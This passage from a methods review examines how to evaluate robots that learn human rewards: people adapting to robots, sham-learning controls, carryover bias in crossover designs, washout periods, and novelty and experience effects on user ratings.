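That robot decided whether to lead or give way by estimating α, the probability that a person who disagrees with it will adopt its goal. α ranges from 0 for a person who never switches to 1 for a person who always does. The robot's reward was 11 for reaching its preferred bottle and 10 for reaching the other, with a penalty of up to 0.32 for each step on which it appeared to disagree with the person. At the full penalty, four steps of disagreement (4 × 0.32 = 1.28) outweighed the 1 point gained by reaching its preferred bottle. The robot learned about the person's goal and willingness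 to switch, but the numbers in its reward never changed.

Everyone did the task three times. Of the 16 people with the mutually adapting robot, 12 switched goals in at least one trial, and 9 were directing the robot to the bottle they had not originally chosen by the last trial. Only 2 of the 17 people whose robot followed them switched at any point. Only one of the people who switched gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behavior.

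The robot's goal matched the user's for none of the 16 people at the start, but for 9 of them by the last trial. The robot's goal had stayed the same, and those nine people had come to share it. A researcher who checked only the last trial could mistake this for the robot having learned what they wanted.

The experiment does not show how deeply participants' preferences changed. They had little reason to care which bottle went first, and some may have moved the joystick the robot's way just to finish the task. Someone whose laptop was in the robot's path would have more reason to insist on their own preference.

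### Trust, and what a missing difference means

After the three trials, participants rated their trust in the robot on a five-point scale. The mutually adapting robot averaged 3.94. The robot that followed people scored higher, but the difference was not significant. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) describe the mutually adapting robot's trust ratings as "comparable" in a later summary, *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*.

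A nonsignificant result doesn't show that two groups are equal, because the data may also be consistent with a large difference. The average trust rating for the mutually adapting robot had a standard error of 0.18, which measures how much the average would vary between samples of people. Suppose the other group had the same standard error and an average 0.2 points higher. The standard error of the difference would be √(0.18² + 0.18²), or about 0.25, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.3 to 0.7. Trust could then be the same in both groups, or more than half a point higher for the robot that followed people.

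To argue that trust is practically equal, researchers need to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then show that the plausible range of differences lies within that limit. Halving the width of that range would require about four times as many people.

Another approach uses a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. Kosch and colleagues used it in experiments where people solved word puzzles that an AI supposedly adapted to them. In the second experiment, people solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the imaginary help and 60.8% without it, and the Bayes factor favored no difference by 7.7 to 1. In the first experiment, describing an AI that read stress from a webcam had no significant effect on expectations (p = 0.086), but the Bayes factor was only 1.2, which is too weak to favor either hypothesis.

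People trusted the robot that ignored the joystick significantly less than they trusted the mutually adapting one (p = 0.010), and they thought it a worse collaborator (p = 0.017). So three trials with a robot did not make people approve of whatever it did. They may have been willing to adopt another goal when the robot responded to them, but less willing to trust a robot that overrode them every time.

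This is weak evidence about how far accommodation can go over a longer period. Participants rated trust only once, so their trust in the unresponsive robot could have been rising, falling or staying level. The researchers also warned only users of the other two robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs, so users of the unresponsive robot may have thought the arm was broken.

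A robot that ignores its user is also a poor stand-in for one with a fixed reward. The coffee arm could keep the same reward all week and still give way whenever its owner pushed it. If the control arm resisted every push while the learning arm yielded, people might prefer the learning arm for that reason alone. Both robots should respond to people the same way, and only the control's reward updates should be switched off.

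### Practice with machines that do not adapt

Some improvement comes from practicing the task, whichever machine a person uses. In *Co-adaptation in a Handwriting Recognition System*, Cheamanunkul and Freund (2014) asked 15 people to play a touch-screen writing game for at least 20 sessions over several days. In each session they wrote all 26 letters as quickly and recognizably as they could. The recognizer updated its model of each person's handwriting after every three to five new examples.

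The researchers scored the person and the recognizer together by how much information got through per second:

rate = (information received per letter) / (average writing time per letter)

Identifying one of 26 equally likely letters with certainty conveys log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits. If a letter takes one second to write, the rate is 4.7 bits per second. If the same letter takes 0.8 seconds and the recognizer still identifies the letter, the rate rises to 5.9 bits per second, although recognition is no better.

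Cheamanunkul and Freund tested what would have happened without machine learning by running the recorded handwriting through the recognizer's original, fixed model. The information rate was still higher in the last five sessions than in the first five (p = 0.0011). People wrote faster (p < 0.0001), but the information received per letter did not change significantly (p = 0.97). Machine adaptation also helped, since the rate was higher with the adapting recognizer than with the fixed one (p < 0.0006), but its added benefit leveled off after about ten sessions.

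Participants did not use the fixed recognizer, which was simulated. They saw scores from the adapting version, so they had no reason to change their letters to suit the fixed one. Cheamanunkul and Freund say a real control group would have been better and treat their result as a lower bound on human learning. The gain they found looks more like the result of general practice at fast writing than of adjustment to one recognizer.

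People can also adjust quickly to a particular machine. In *First Contact* (Reddy, Levine and Dragan, 2022), 12 people moved a cursor to targets with a mouse whose direction had been rotated by software. In one phase, they used five random, fixed rotations for 10 attempts each. In the other, an algorithm changed the rotation after every 10 attempts, looking for mappings in which people's commands had a clear, consistent relation to the cursor's movement. Because the rotation stayed the same within each block of 10 attempts, people's progress within a block is visible, and they did get better at using the mouse.

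The algorithm tended to settle on a mapping that moved the cursor either in the same direction as the mouse or in the opposite direction. Few people would ask for a reversed mouse, but participants compensated fairly easily by aiming the opposite way. They had more trouble with rotations near 90 degrees. A learned interface can therefore perform well because people find its mapping easy to work around.

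Participants also judged whether they or the system had improved, on seven-point scales:

| Statement | Random fixed rotations | Learning interface |
|---|---|---|
| "The system improved over time" | 3.33 | 5.83 |
| "I improved at using the system over time" | 5.58 | 6.08 |
| "I felt in control" | 4.08 | 4.92 |

Only the difference in whether the system improved was significant (p < 0.01). With the fixed rotations, people generally credited the improvement to themselves. This is encouraging, and robot studies could easily ask both questions. However, people can see at once whether a cursor is going the right way, but they have to guess a robot's reward from its behavior. The comparison was also uneven because people made 50 attempts with the fixed rotations and up to 300 with the learning interface.

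### Machines falsely described as adaptive

People are less reliable at judging whether a machine has adapted when someone has told them that it will. In their first experiment, Kosch and colleagues gave every group the same puzzles but told some people that the puzzles would get easier or harder depending on their mistakes. On a scale from 5 to 35, those people rated the system's adaptation to their performance at 23.5 on average, against 17.4 for people told that nothing would adapt. People told that the AI responded to stress also reported more adaptation to stress.

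In the second experiment, each person solved puzzles with and without the supposed AI. Performance ratings from before and after the puzzles averaged 4.31 out of 7 with the AI and 2.93 without it. Ratings fell after the puzzles, but by about the same amount in both conditions, so experience did not remove the advantage. The description alone raised ratings by more than a point, which could hide a real difference between two learned rewards.

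Telling participants that a robot may learn badly is unlikely to replace a sham-learning control, because the warning may not lower their expectations. In *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023) gave people a task in which they had to tell letters apart. They told participants that an AI would either improve or worsen their performance by adapting the interface, although no AI was present. Participants expected to do well with the AI whichever description they had heard, and on average they performed somewhat better when they thought it was active. A replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations.

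Later results have been mixed. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students the same ordinary mouse under three descriptions: a normal mouse, one with AI that predicted movements, and one with AI that used signals from a sensor on the user's other hand. Expected performance was 3.61 out of 7 for the normal mouse and about 5.6 for both imaginary AI systems. After the students used them, however, reported workload, reported usability, speed and accuracy did not differ significantly.

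The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a smaller one, and the researchers note that their results are consistent with no difference but do not confirm it. Interview responses also differed from the questionnaire results. Most participants said they had noticed some AI support, and several described the predictive version as smoother or faster. The more elaborate sensor story may have reduced usability, which averaged 73 out of 100 with the sensor and 83 for the other two versions, though this difference was not significant in the researchers' final analysis.

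These studies show that describing a system as adaptive usually raises expectations, but they don't establish a standard amount to subtract from ratings given after use. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the mouse may have kept its ratings steady. A robot arm is much less familiar to most people, so the description could affect its ratings more, but none of these experiments tested one. A robot study therefore needs its own sham-learning group.

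The deception may be harder to maintain with a robot, since an owner who corrects the same near miss five times may conclude that the arm isn't learning. Small variations in its paths could make this less obvious, as long as they don't make its behavior better or worse overall. Wang and colleagues used a similar deception, but only for one session. In a week-long study, researchers would need to ask participants afterward whether they had believed it. If many had not, the sham group's ratings would reflect how people judge a robot that ignores their teaching, and the learning robot would look better than its reward justifies.

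## Crossover designs and washout periods

Comparing separate groups takes many participants, because some people rate every robot more generously than others do. In a two-period crossover, each person uses both robots, so researchers can compare that person's two ratings. They randomly assign half the participants to use robot A first and the other half to use robot B first.

Shi and Ye (2023), in *Behavioral Carry-Over Effect and Power Consideration in Crossover Trials*, calculate how many people this saves. Let ρ be the correlation between a person's two ratings. If the robots' true difference and the spread of ratings are the same in both periods, then:

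(people needed for a crossover) / (people needed for separate groups) = (1 − ρ) / 2

If each person's ratings of the two robots have a correlation of 0.5, a crossover with 24 people is as precise as a study of separate groups with 96. This calculation assumes that using the first robot doesn't affect how people rate the second. But after a week with one robot arm, people may bring new skills, habits and standards to the next one. This effect, called carryover, can bias the comparison.

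### Deriving the estimate

Suppose robot A learns from its user and robot B is a control with a fixed reward. Participants use each robot for a week and rate it at the end of that week. A simple model of the average ratings has three parts:

- **Treatment:** mA and mB are the ratings each robot gets from people who meet it first.
- **Period:** p is the change from the first week to the second that would happen whichever robot came first, for example because people get better at the task or bored with the study.
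- **Carryover:** λA is what a week with A adds to the later rating of B, and λB is what a week with B adds to the later rating of A.

| Order | First rating | Second rating |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | mA | mB + p + λA |
| B, then A | mB | mA + p + λB |

Subtracting the rating of B from the rating of A gives a different result for each order:

A, then B: mA − (mB + p + λA) = (mA − mB) − p − λA

B, then A: (mA + p + λB) − mB = (mA − mB) + p + λB

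The crossover estimate is the average of these two lines. The period effect cancels, because it lowers one and raises the other by the same amount. The carryover terms do not cancel in general:

Estimate = (mA − mB) − (λA − λB) / 2

Suppose people who start with the fixed robot rate it 4.0 and people who start with the learning robot rate it 5.0, so the learning robot's true advantage is 1.0 point. Ratings rise by 0.3 in the second week regardless of order. Carryover is 0.8 after the learning robot and 0.2 after the fixed one.

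| Order | First week | Second week | Learning robot minus fixed robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, then fixed | 5.0 | 4.0 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 5.1 | −0.1 |
| Fixed, then learning | 4.0 | 5.0 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 5.5 | 1.5 |

The average of −0.1 and 1.5 is 0.7, so the study underestimates the advantage by 0.3 points. People who started with the learning robot rated the fixed one slightly higher, perhaps because they had become good at working with an arm by the time they used it.

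### When the order does not balance out

Using both orders, called counterbalancing, removes the period effect, but it removes carryover only if λA equals λB. If both were 0.8 in the example, the estimate would be exactly 1.0. Ho and Min (2025) point out in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs* that researchers usually cannot verify this equality in advance. A learning robot and a fixed one give people different experiences, so there is little reason to expect equal carryover from them.

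Carryover can also exaggerate a difference. Someone who has spent a week with an arm that suits them may be less patient with one that doesn't. If λA were −0.4 and λB were still 0.2, the estimate would be 1.3 instead of 1.0. Wang and colleagues found that people supervised a competent arm more strictly, which makes such a contrast plausible.

Shi and Ye show that when carryover shrinks the estimate, a test of whether A is better than B produces no extra false positives but misses more real differences. When carryover inflates the estimate, false positives become more common. A researcher can therefore treat a crossover test as conservative only if they have reason to think carryover shrinks the estimate.

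Even if carryover were equal, the result would still include some accommodation. People who believe that robot A learns from them may give it unearned credit in whichever week they use it, which raises mA. Changing the order does not remove this effect, so robot B should be a sham-learning robot.

### Practice and policy in a wearable robotic hand

Practice can affect performance more than the robot does. In *One Body, Two Minds*, Koczy, Zhang and colleagues (2026) strapped a robotic hand to the forearms of 44 people. The wearer moved the hand near a tool, such as a drill or an ice-cream scoop, and a policy trained on human demonstrations controlled when and how the hand grasped it. The policy copied the demonstrations without inferring a reward, so the study is relevant to user adaptation and order effects rather than to reward learning.

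Each person practiced for 5 to 10 minutes and then completed three trials of the same five tasks. The hand used a different policy in each trial. The policies differed in the backgrounds of their training images: policy A had random video, B had random still pictures, and C had the original plain green screen. The researchers used all six possible policy orders, with six to eight people in each.

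Average completion time fell from 306 seconds in the first trial to 251 in the second and 235 in the third, a drop of 23.3% (p < 0.001). The fastest policy averaged 249 seconds and the slowest 280, a difference of 12.5% that was not significant (p = 0.273). If everyone had used the policies in the same order, practice would have given the last policy an advantage of about 71 seconds over the first, more than twice the largest gap between policies.

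Koczy and colleagues found no significant difference in speed, but this is weaker evidence of equal speed than it seems, because they compared the policies with statistical tests meant for separate groups. These tests ignore that each person used all three policies, so they lose the crossover's main advantage. Even so, the study found a difference in reliability (p = 0.020). People completed 93.6% of tasks with policy C, 83.6% with A and 84.5% with B.

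The order also affected people's preferences. Asked which policy was best overall, 22 people chose the one from their last trial, 13 the one from their second and 8 the one from their first. They may have credited the last policy with their own improvement, or remembered it best. By policy, the votes were 16 for A, 11 for B and 16 for C. Koczy and colleagues suggest that people valued A for its intuitive control and C for its success rate. But if people had voted purely by position in the session, A, B and C would have received about 14, 14 and 15 votes. With 43 voters, the result is too close to that to show that people preferred any of the policies.

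Unequal carryover is possible here too. The researchers think policy C grasped only when the camera's view closely matched its training images, so people had to position the hand carefully. Someone who learned this with C may have done better with A afterward, while someone used to A, which was less strict about hand position, may have struggled with C. The study describes no washout between trials, and its groups of six to eight people are too small to measure differences in carryover.

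Some studies give every participant the same order. In *Randomised versus fixed trial order in repeated exposure VR studies* (2026), Alam and Bazilinskyy compared two runs of an experiment in which people stood at a virtual curb and pressed a trigger whenever crossing in front of an automated vehicle felt unsafe. Fifty people saw the 40 trials in individually randomized orders, and another 50 saw them in one fixed order. People marked crossing as unsafe about 34% of the time in both runs. Only one of the three average questionnaire ratings differed significantly.

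The fixed order did affect what the researchers could conclude about learning. Vehicles that yielded were more common early in that sequence, and vehicles with an external display switched on were more common late. In the fixed-order run, people's ratings of how well they understood the vehicle's intention rose more steeply over the session than in the randomized run. The difference disappeared when the researchers analyzed the ratings by how many relevant trials people had already seen instead of how far into the session they were. The two runs used different participants, and another fixed order might have had different effects. But researchers who always present a robot task with the easy table first and the cluttered one last would have the same trouble separating the effects of practice from those of a change in the task.

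### Why waiting may not be enough

Researchers often leave a gap between conditions, called a washout, to let the effects of the first condition fade. In drug trials, they can base its length on the drug's half-life, the time the body takes to remove half of it. After five half-lives, about 3% (1/2⁵) of the drug remains, and a common recommendation is to wait at least that long.

Most other treatments have no equivalent figure. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease* reviews 36 trials, half of them testing drugs. All 18 drug trials had a washout, lasting from one day to 12 weeks, but only two justified its length. The other 18 tested treatments such as exercise and brain stimulation. Nine of these had no washout, and the other nine had one but did not justify its length.

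*A Primer for Conducting Experiments in Human–Robot Interaction* (Hoffman and Zhao, 2020) recommends counterbalancing. Where that is impractical, it suggests long breaks, sometimes of several days, and a practice run before data collection. A break should relieve fatigue and a practice run can reduce the novelty, but neither makes people forget how to work with a robot.

Shi and Ye use the term "behavioral carry-over effect" for the lasting influence of a treatment that changes people's behavior. Their example is an HIV-prevention trial in which young women used a monthly vaginal ring and a daily pill in random order. The ring needs no attention for a month once it is in place, so someone used to it may find a daily pill more of a burden than someone who starts with pills, and may skip more of them. The trial had no washout period because withholding protection would have been unethical,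 but a washout would not necessarily have undone the habit. Jiang and Ding (2026), in *Principled analysis of crossover designs*, likewise list learning and adaptation among the effects that can outlast a washout.

Suppose the carryover of 0.8 after the learning robot consists of 0.5 points of goodwill, which halves every day, and 0.3 points of skill, which does not fade. The 0.2 points after the fixed robot are all goodwill. After a five-day washout, carryover is about 0.32 after the learning robot and 0.01 after the fixed one. The crossover estimate rises from 0.70 to about 0.85, but waiting another month would not bring it any closer to 1.0.

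Besides skill, a user's habits and tolerances may carry over from the first robot to the second. The owner of a coffee-carrying arm may keep demonstrating in the exaggerated way that worked on the first robot, or may no longer mind near misses with the laptop. When both robots learn from demonstrations, the second gets a more experienced teacher, so carryover changes the reward it infers as well as the rating it receives.

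Researchers can also use what Shi and Ye call an active washout, in which people start the next treatment immediately but researchers delay measuring until its effects have settled. In a robot study, participants would use the second arm for several sessions before rating it, which gives them time to unlearn habits that suited only the first. This may take hours, since novices needed 109 minutes of walking to become expert with an exoskeleton. The delay also gives participants more practice, so both orders need the same delay before each rating.

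### Testing for carryover first

Researchers who cannot be sure that a washout worked might check for carryover before deciding how to analyze the data. Grizzle proposed such a procedure in 1965. The researcher first tests whether carryover differs between the two orders. If the difference is not significant, the researcher uses both periods. Otherwise, the researcher discards the second period and compares the groups on the first alone.

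The test uses the total of each person's two ratings. From the model's table, the average total is mA + mB + p + λA for people who start with A and mA + mB + p + λB for people who start with B, so the averages differ by λA − λB. In the example, the averages are 10.1 and 9.5, a difference of 0.6.

The trouble is that the totals come from different people, so the test loses the precision that made the crossover attractive. Suppose the example study has 24 participants, ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 in each week, and a person's two ratings have a correlation of 0.5. The expected results and their standard errors would be:

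| Quantity | Expected value | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Crossover estimate of the advantage | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| Advantage in the first week only | 1.0 | 0.490 |
| Difference in carryover | 0.6 | 0.849 |

The carryover test would detect the difference only about 11% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the study would need about 380 people. A comparison of first-week ratings would need only about 45 people to detect the learning robot's advantage equally often.

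Liu and Zhang (2026) make this argument in general form in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*. They show that the carryover test has less power than a simple first-period comparison when carryover is no larger than the treatment effect and people's two responses are positively correlated. A study large enough for a reliable carryover test would therefore be large enough to estimate the treatment effect from the first period alone. In a small study, a nonsignificant test is very weak evidence that carryover is absent.

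Liu and Zhang illustrate the problem with a survey that asked 453 people about government spending on the same kind of program, called "welfare" in one question and "assistance to the poor" in the other. The carryover test was not significant. They then created artificial carryover by subtracting 0.20 points, on a three-point scale, from one group's second answers, and the test was still not significant.

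Choosing the analysis based on the result of the carryover test causes a further error, even when there is no carryover. The test is most likely to be significant when the first-period difference is unusually large or small by chance. The researcher then discards the second period and reports that unusual difference. In simulations based on the spending survey, 95% confidence intervals from the two-stage procedure contained the true value 92.4% of the time when carryover was equal and 43.3% of the time when it differed by 0.19 points.

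Peter Freeman exposed these flaws in 1989, and many statisticians abandoned the procedure. Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, notes that people still use it more than 30 years later. Hoffman and Zhao advise researchers always to test for order effects. Reporting such a test does no harm unless researchers use its result to decide which ratings to keep.

### Choosing the analysis in advance

The safest alternative is to commit beforehand to using the first-period ratings as the main result. Nobody has used the other robot by then, so there is no carryover between robots. However, the estimate is less precise, and in the example the standard error doubles from 0.245 to 0.490. Researchers can still collect the second period and report it separately.

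Using the first week alone improves the chance of finding a difference only when carryover is large. In the example, the crossover has more power unless the carryover difference reaches 1.0 point, which is as large as the true advantage. *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial* (1986) similarly concludes that, for treatments of chronic disease, the amount of carryover needed to make separate groups preferable is substantial and unlikely in many situations. But smaller carryover still biases the crossover's estimate of how large the advantage is, and a larger study makes that estimate more precise without removing the bias.

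Liu and Zhang recommend a sensitivity analysis, which asks how unequal carryover would have to be to overturn a significant result. Let t be the crossover estimate divided by its standard error. The smallest carryover difference that would remove significance at the 5% level is:

Threshold = 2 × (1 − 1.96 / |t|) × estimate

In the example, t is 0.7 / 0.245, or about 2.86, and the learning robot's advantage would stop being significant if λB exceeded λA by at least 0.44 points. A researcher can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible. If practice with the learning robot helps people use the fixed one, λA is larger than λB and the true advantage is larger than the estimate. If using the learning robot first makes the fixed one seem worse by comparison, λA could be negative, and a contrast effect of half a point would be enough to put the finding in doubt.

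Liu and Zhang applied this method to eight published papers with significant results. The estimated carryover difference averaged 35% of the treatment effect, while the difference needed to overturn the results averaged 117%. Most of those experiments were much larger than a typical robot study. In the smallest, with a sample of 24, the estimated difference was 52% of the effect and only 43% was needed to overturn the result, although the carryover was in the direction that hides an effect. Teaching a robot for a week is also a much more substantial experience than answering a survey question, so a robot study should allow for more carryover than these figures suggest.

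When the two orders have different numbers of people, researchers need to average the individual differences within each order first, and then average the two results. If 16 people in the example started with the learning robot and 8 with the fixed one, this method would still give 0.7. Averaging all 24 differences together would give 0.43, because the period effect would no longer cancel.

### Adding people who do not switch

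A crossover can include groups that keep the same robot throughout. Jiang and Ding analyze a design with the four sequences AA, AB, BA and BB. Groups AB and BB both use robot B in the second week and differ only in the robot they used first. Comparing their second ratings therefore measures the carryover from A onto B, relative to staying with B. Likewise, comparing BA with AA measures the carryover from B onto A.

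The BA and BB groups are especially useful for evaluating a learned reward. Both spend the first week with the fixed robot, and then the BA group switches. From their second ratings, we can compare a new reward with the old one among people who have had the same experience of the old one. This is close to the comparison Y(r₁, h₁) − Y(r₀, h₁), which the before-and-after study cannot make. Liu and Zhang note that unequal carryover does not threaten designs in which everyone starts with the same condition. Of the 33 papers they classified, 14 used such a design.

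Robot A must already have its learned reward before the switch. If it is still learning in the second week, its users will experience a changing robot, and their exposure will no longer match that of the people who stayed with B. The design also compares different people, so it needs larger groups than an ordinary crossover. Researchers can recover some precision by adjusting for each person's first-week rating.

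### Teaching before, during and after robot guidance

Whether people return to their old ways is itself something researchers can measure. Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations*, recorded how 26 people taught a simulated arm to push a cube past an obstacle. Participants used a joystick and gave 10 successful demonstrations in each of four phases:

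1. They chose the starting positions themselves.
2. The robot chose the starting positions and asked for demonstrations from them.
3. They chose the starting positions again.
4. They chose starting positions for a new task with a second obstacle.

In the second phase, the robot asked half the participants for demonstrations near the goal at first, then gradually farther away. With the other half, it used an existing method called EARLY to request demonstrations where the learning algorithm was most uncertain. The programmers supplied the task's reward, so any lasting change was in how participants taught, not in what they wanted from the arm.

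After the gradual requests, seven people (53.8%) said they had changed their strategy in the third phase, choosing situations of increasing difficulty. After EARLY's requests, five (38.5%) said they had changed theirs, often without understanding why the robot had needed help in those places. Some participants had therefore learned a teaching method from the robot and kept using it when the robot no longer chose the situations.

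The researchers also trained policies on the demonstrations from each phase. From the first phase to the third, the median increase in success rate was 15 percentage points in the gradual group and zero in the EARLY group (p < 0.05). On the new task, the median success rate was 45% in the gradual group and zero in the EARLY group (p < 0.01). The teaching style may have carried over to a task that people had never taught under guidance. But each group's policies were trained with that group's own algorithm, and the gradual algorithm had also learned better from an expert's demonstrations, so the difference between the groups could be partly due to the algorithms.

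Practice could also explain the improvement. By the third phase, everyone had given at least 20 successful demonstrations, and no comparison group taught without guidance throughout. The study also doesn't report a delay between the second and third phases, so it measures what remained immediately after guidance ended and can't show whether the change would last.

### Using a washout as a measurement

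A washout of a week or more could answer that question. Researchers would collect demonstrations before people meet the robot, again at the end of their time with it, and a third time after the robot has been away. For the coffee arm, they could measure the average distance people keep between the cup and the laptop:

Share of the change that lasts = (distance after the washout − distance at the start) / (distance at the end of use − distance at the start)

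Suppose an owner keeps the cup 20 centimeters from the laptop at the start and 35 centimeters away after a month with the robot. If the distance is 23 centimeters after the washout, 3 of the 15 centimeters of change remain, or 20%, and most of the change depended on the robot's presence. If the distance is 32 centimeters, 80% of the change remains. A comparison group should give demonstrations on the same three occasions without using the robot in between, because repeating the task can change how people do it. Each occasion also needs several demonstrations, since one person's paths vary by a few centimeters.

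The third set of demonstrations must not recreate the conditions that caused the change. If the owner guides the same arm and watches it respond, they may start accommodating it again within minutes. Researchers could switch off the arm's learning and have the owner guide it without seeing it move on its own. They could also ask the owner to carry a cup across the table by hand, without the robot.

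Having the owner carry the cup by hand helps distinguish between explanations for a lasting change. An owner who keeps the cup 32 centimeters from the laptop when guiding the arm, but only 20 when carrying it by hand, has probably kept a teaching style. If the distance is 32 centimeters both times, the owner may have come to care more about the laptop, or may have formed a habit of movement. Moving the laptop to an unfamiliar place would make a simple habit less likely to produce the same distance.

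Researchers can also infer a reward from each set of demonstrations and compare how the three rewards rank the same new paths. If the robot's reward agrees with demonstrations from the end of its stay but with neither of the other sets, it may describe the owner's behavior around that robot more accurately than it describes what the owner wants. If it agrees with all three, a temporary adjustment is a less likely explanation.

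The original pattern may be wrong even if the owner returns to it. A robot might prompt the owner to attend to the laptop, as in the study by Merker and colleagues. If the owner later forgets that prompt, they may go back to watching only the cup and let the arm pass close to the laptop again. The first and third sets of demonstrations would then agree, but the second set, from the robot's stay, would be the better guide to what the owner wants.

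## Naive and experienced evaluators

A washout is meant to return practiced users to roughly their state before they used the robot. Researchers can instead recruit people who have never used it and compare their rating of the learned reward, Y(r₁, h₀), with practiced users' rating, Y(r₁, h₁).

Suppose people who have worked with the coffee arm for a week rate it 6 out of 7, and newcomers then use the same arm with the same learned reward. If the newcomers also rate it about 6, the experienced users' approval is unlikely to come from a week of adjusting to the arm. If the newcomers rate it 4.5, the ratings don't show why the two groups differ.

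Naive and experienced evaluators need to judge the robot by the same goal. A newcomer who doesn't mind coffee near a laptop may give the arm a low rating for taking a detour that its owner wanted. Assigning the reward avoids this problem, but newcomers can still rate the robot higher out of politeness or because they believe it has learned, as easily as owners can.

### Novelty in newcomers' ratings

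Matching ratings from newcomers and owners can also mislead, because newcomers may like a robot for being new. Suppose a robot arm deserves a 4.5. Newcomers add a point because it is exciting, and owners add a point because they have grown used to it. Both groups rate it 5.5, and the researcher wrongly concludes that accommodation played no part.

*How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?* (2026), a study of a navigation robot for blind people, cites research on large displays and virtual-reality learning in which novelty effects were strongest just after people got a system or it changed. If the same is true of robots, an updated reward could make an arm briefly feel new again to its owner, and a rating taken that day would be too high.

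In *Long-term evaluation of a social robot in real homes*, de Graaf, Ben Allouch and van Dijk (2016) placed 70 robots in users' homes for up to six months and questioned the users at six points. Evaluations fell at first and rose later. The researchers link the rise to the mere-exposure effect, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. A study that recruited its "experienced" users during the dip would get lower ratings than it would from the same people some months later.

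Other studies find no dip. In *Creating a Robot Coach for Mindfulness and Wellbeing* (2020), ratings of the robot's motion and conversation rose over repeated sessions, but general impressions, measured with items from the widely used Godspeed questionnaire, did not change. A human coach operated the robot remotely, so it conversed better than most robots could at the time. The researchers suspect that Godspeed may not suit long-term studies. If so, whether experience appears to matter could depend on which questions are asked.

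Novelty also affects who takes part. *Social Robots in the Wild and the Novelty Effect* describes a wine-recommending robot in a small supermarket that attracted people with no intention of buying wine. Their behavior suggested a very different opinion of the robot than the surveys did. A sample of volunteers who come to a laboratory because they want to see a robot may have a similar bias.

Researchers don't agree on when novelty ends. In a review of 120 long-term studies, *Long-term interactions with social robots*, Matheus, Ramnauth and colleagues (2025) counted a study as long-term if the same users had more than three sessions across three consecutive days. That is a short period compared with the months over which opinions changed in de Graaf's homes. Smedegaard, in *Novelty Knows No Boundaries*, argues that the field has no shared definition of novelty, since different disciplines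 use the word for surprise, unfamiliarity and departures from routine. An arm can stop being surprising after ten trips but remain unfamiliar for weeks, so researchers need to decide which of these a newcomer's rating should include.

### Why practiced users may rate a robot higher

When practiced users give higher ratings, they may simply have gotten used to the machine. Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of gait pattern personalization*, had ten people walk in an exoskeleton that moved their legs along a set path. One path was predicted from the walker's body measurements, age and speed, one was the average from a database of walkers, and one was picked at random from the database. The researchers expected people to prefer the personalized path. They found no significant difference between the three, but people rated later trials as more comfortable and natural than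 the first. With only ten participants, the study could have missed a modest preference for the personalized path.

Practiced users may also be right about something that newcomers can't yet judge. According to *Optimized hip-knee-ankle exoskeleton assistance reduces the metabolic cost of walking*, experienced participants can walk comfortably with stronger assistance than naive ones can. Both groups could therefore be rating a strong setting accurately when experienced users call it good and naive users call it bad. An owner may also know from experience that the coffee arm hesitates whenever a phone is on the table, a fault that a newcomer would not discover in two trips.

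Exposure does not always make people more compliant. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) tested algorithms that choose robot actions to influence what people do. These algorithms treated a person's response to a given action as fixed, so they worked for a handful of interactions and then failed as people adapted.

The remaining possibility is that nobody changed, but dissatisfied people were more likely to leave. Suppose 40 people take home a robot arm that makes coffee. Half would rate it 6 and half would rate it 3, for an average of 4.5. A month later, 16 of the satisfied people and 4 of the dissatisfied people still use it. Their average rating is (16 × 6 + 4 × 3) / 20 = 5.4. These experienced users rate the arm 0.9 points higher than the original 40 did, although no one's opinion has changed.

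Researchers can separate leniency from better judgment by showing both groups a second arm with a fault they have planted, such as a reward that ignores the laptop. These are invented ratings for two ways experience could work:

| Raters | Correct reward | Faulty reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Practiced users who became lenient | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Practiced users who learned to judge | 5.6 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

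Lenient users like both robot arms more. Users who have learned what to look for like the arm that learned the correct reward slightly more and the faulty one much less. Participants should only watch the arms, so that their skill at handling them doesn't affect the results. This test doesn't account for people who dropped out. To do that, researchers have to control who gains experience.

### Recruited and assigned experience

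Most comparisons recruit people who already have experience. In *Adaptation to a Whole-Body Powered Exoskeleton*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared six novices with five experienced users as they moved an 11.3-kilogram bag between shelves in a 158-kilogram powered suit. The researchers adjusted the suit to each person at the start, then kept its settings constant, so any improvement came from the wearer. In their first session, novices took up to about 117% longer than the experienced group. By the third, they took about 59% longer, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Their hand movements were still significantly jerkier.

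The novices' progress is good evidence of learning, because it compares the same people over time in a suit that did not change. The remaining gap between them and the experienced users is harder to interpret. The experienced users had practiced for at least three months while the manufacturer was developing the prototype, and engineers had confirmed their proficiency, so anyone who had practiced that long without mastering the suit would not have qualified. The novices might have closed the gap with more practice, or some of them might never have closed it.

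Random assignment removes this doubt. Researchers recruit only newcomers and decide by lot who gets experience before everyone rates the same robot. A third group is useful here, because the results from Luciani and colleagues suggest that people get used to a type of machine as well as to one particular program. Suppose 90 people are split equally and the average ratings of the coffee arm are:

- 4.6 from people with no practice
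- 5.4 from people who spent a week with a different arm
- 5.6 from people who spent a week with this arm

General familiarity with robot arms then accounts for 0.8 of the 1-point gap, and adjustment to this particular arm for 0.2. Researchers need ratings from everyone they assigned, including those who gave up on the third day, because excluding them recreates the selection problem that random assignment should prevent.

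### How preferences move with experience

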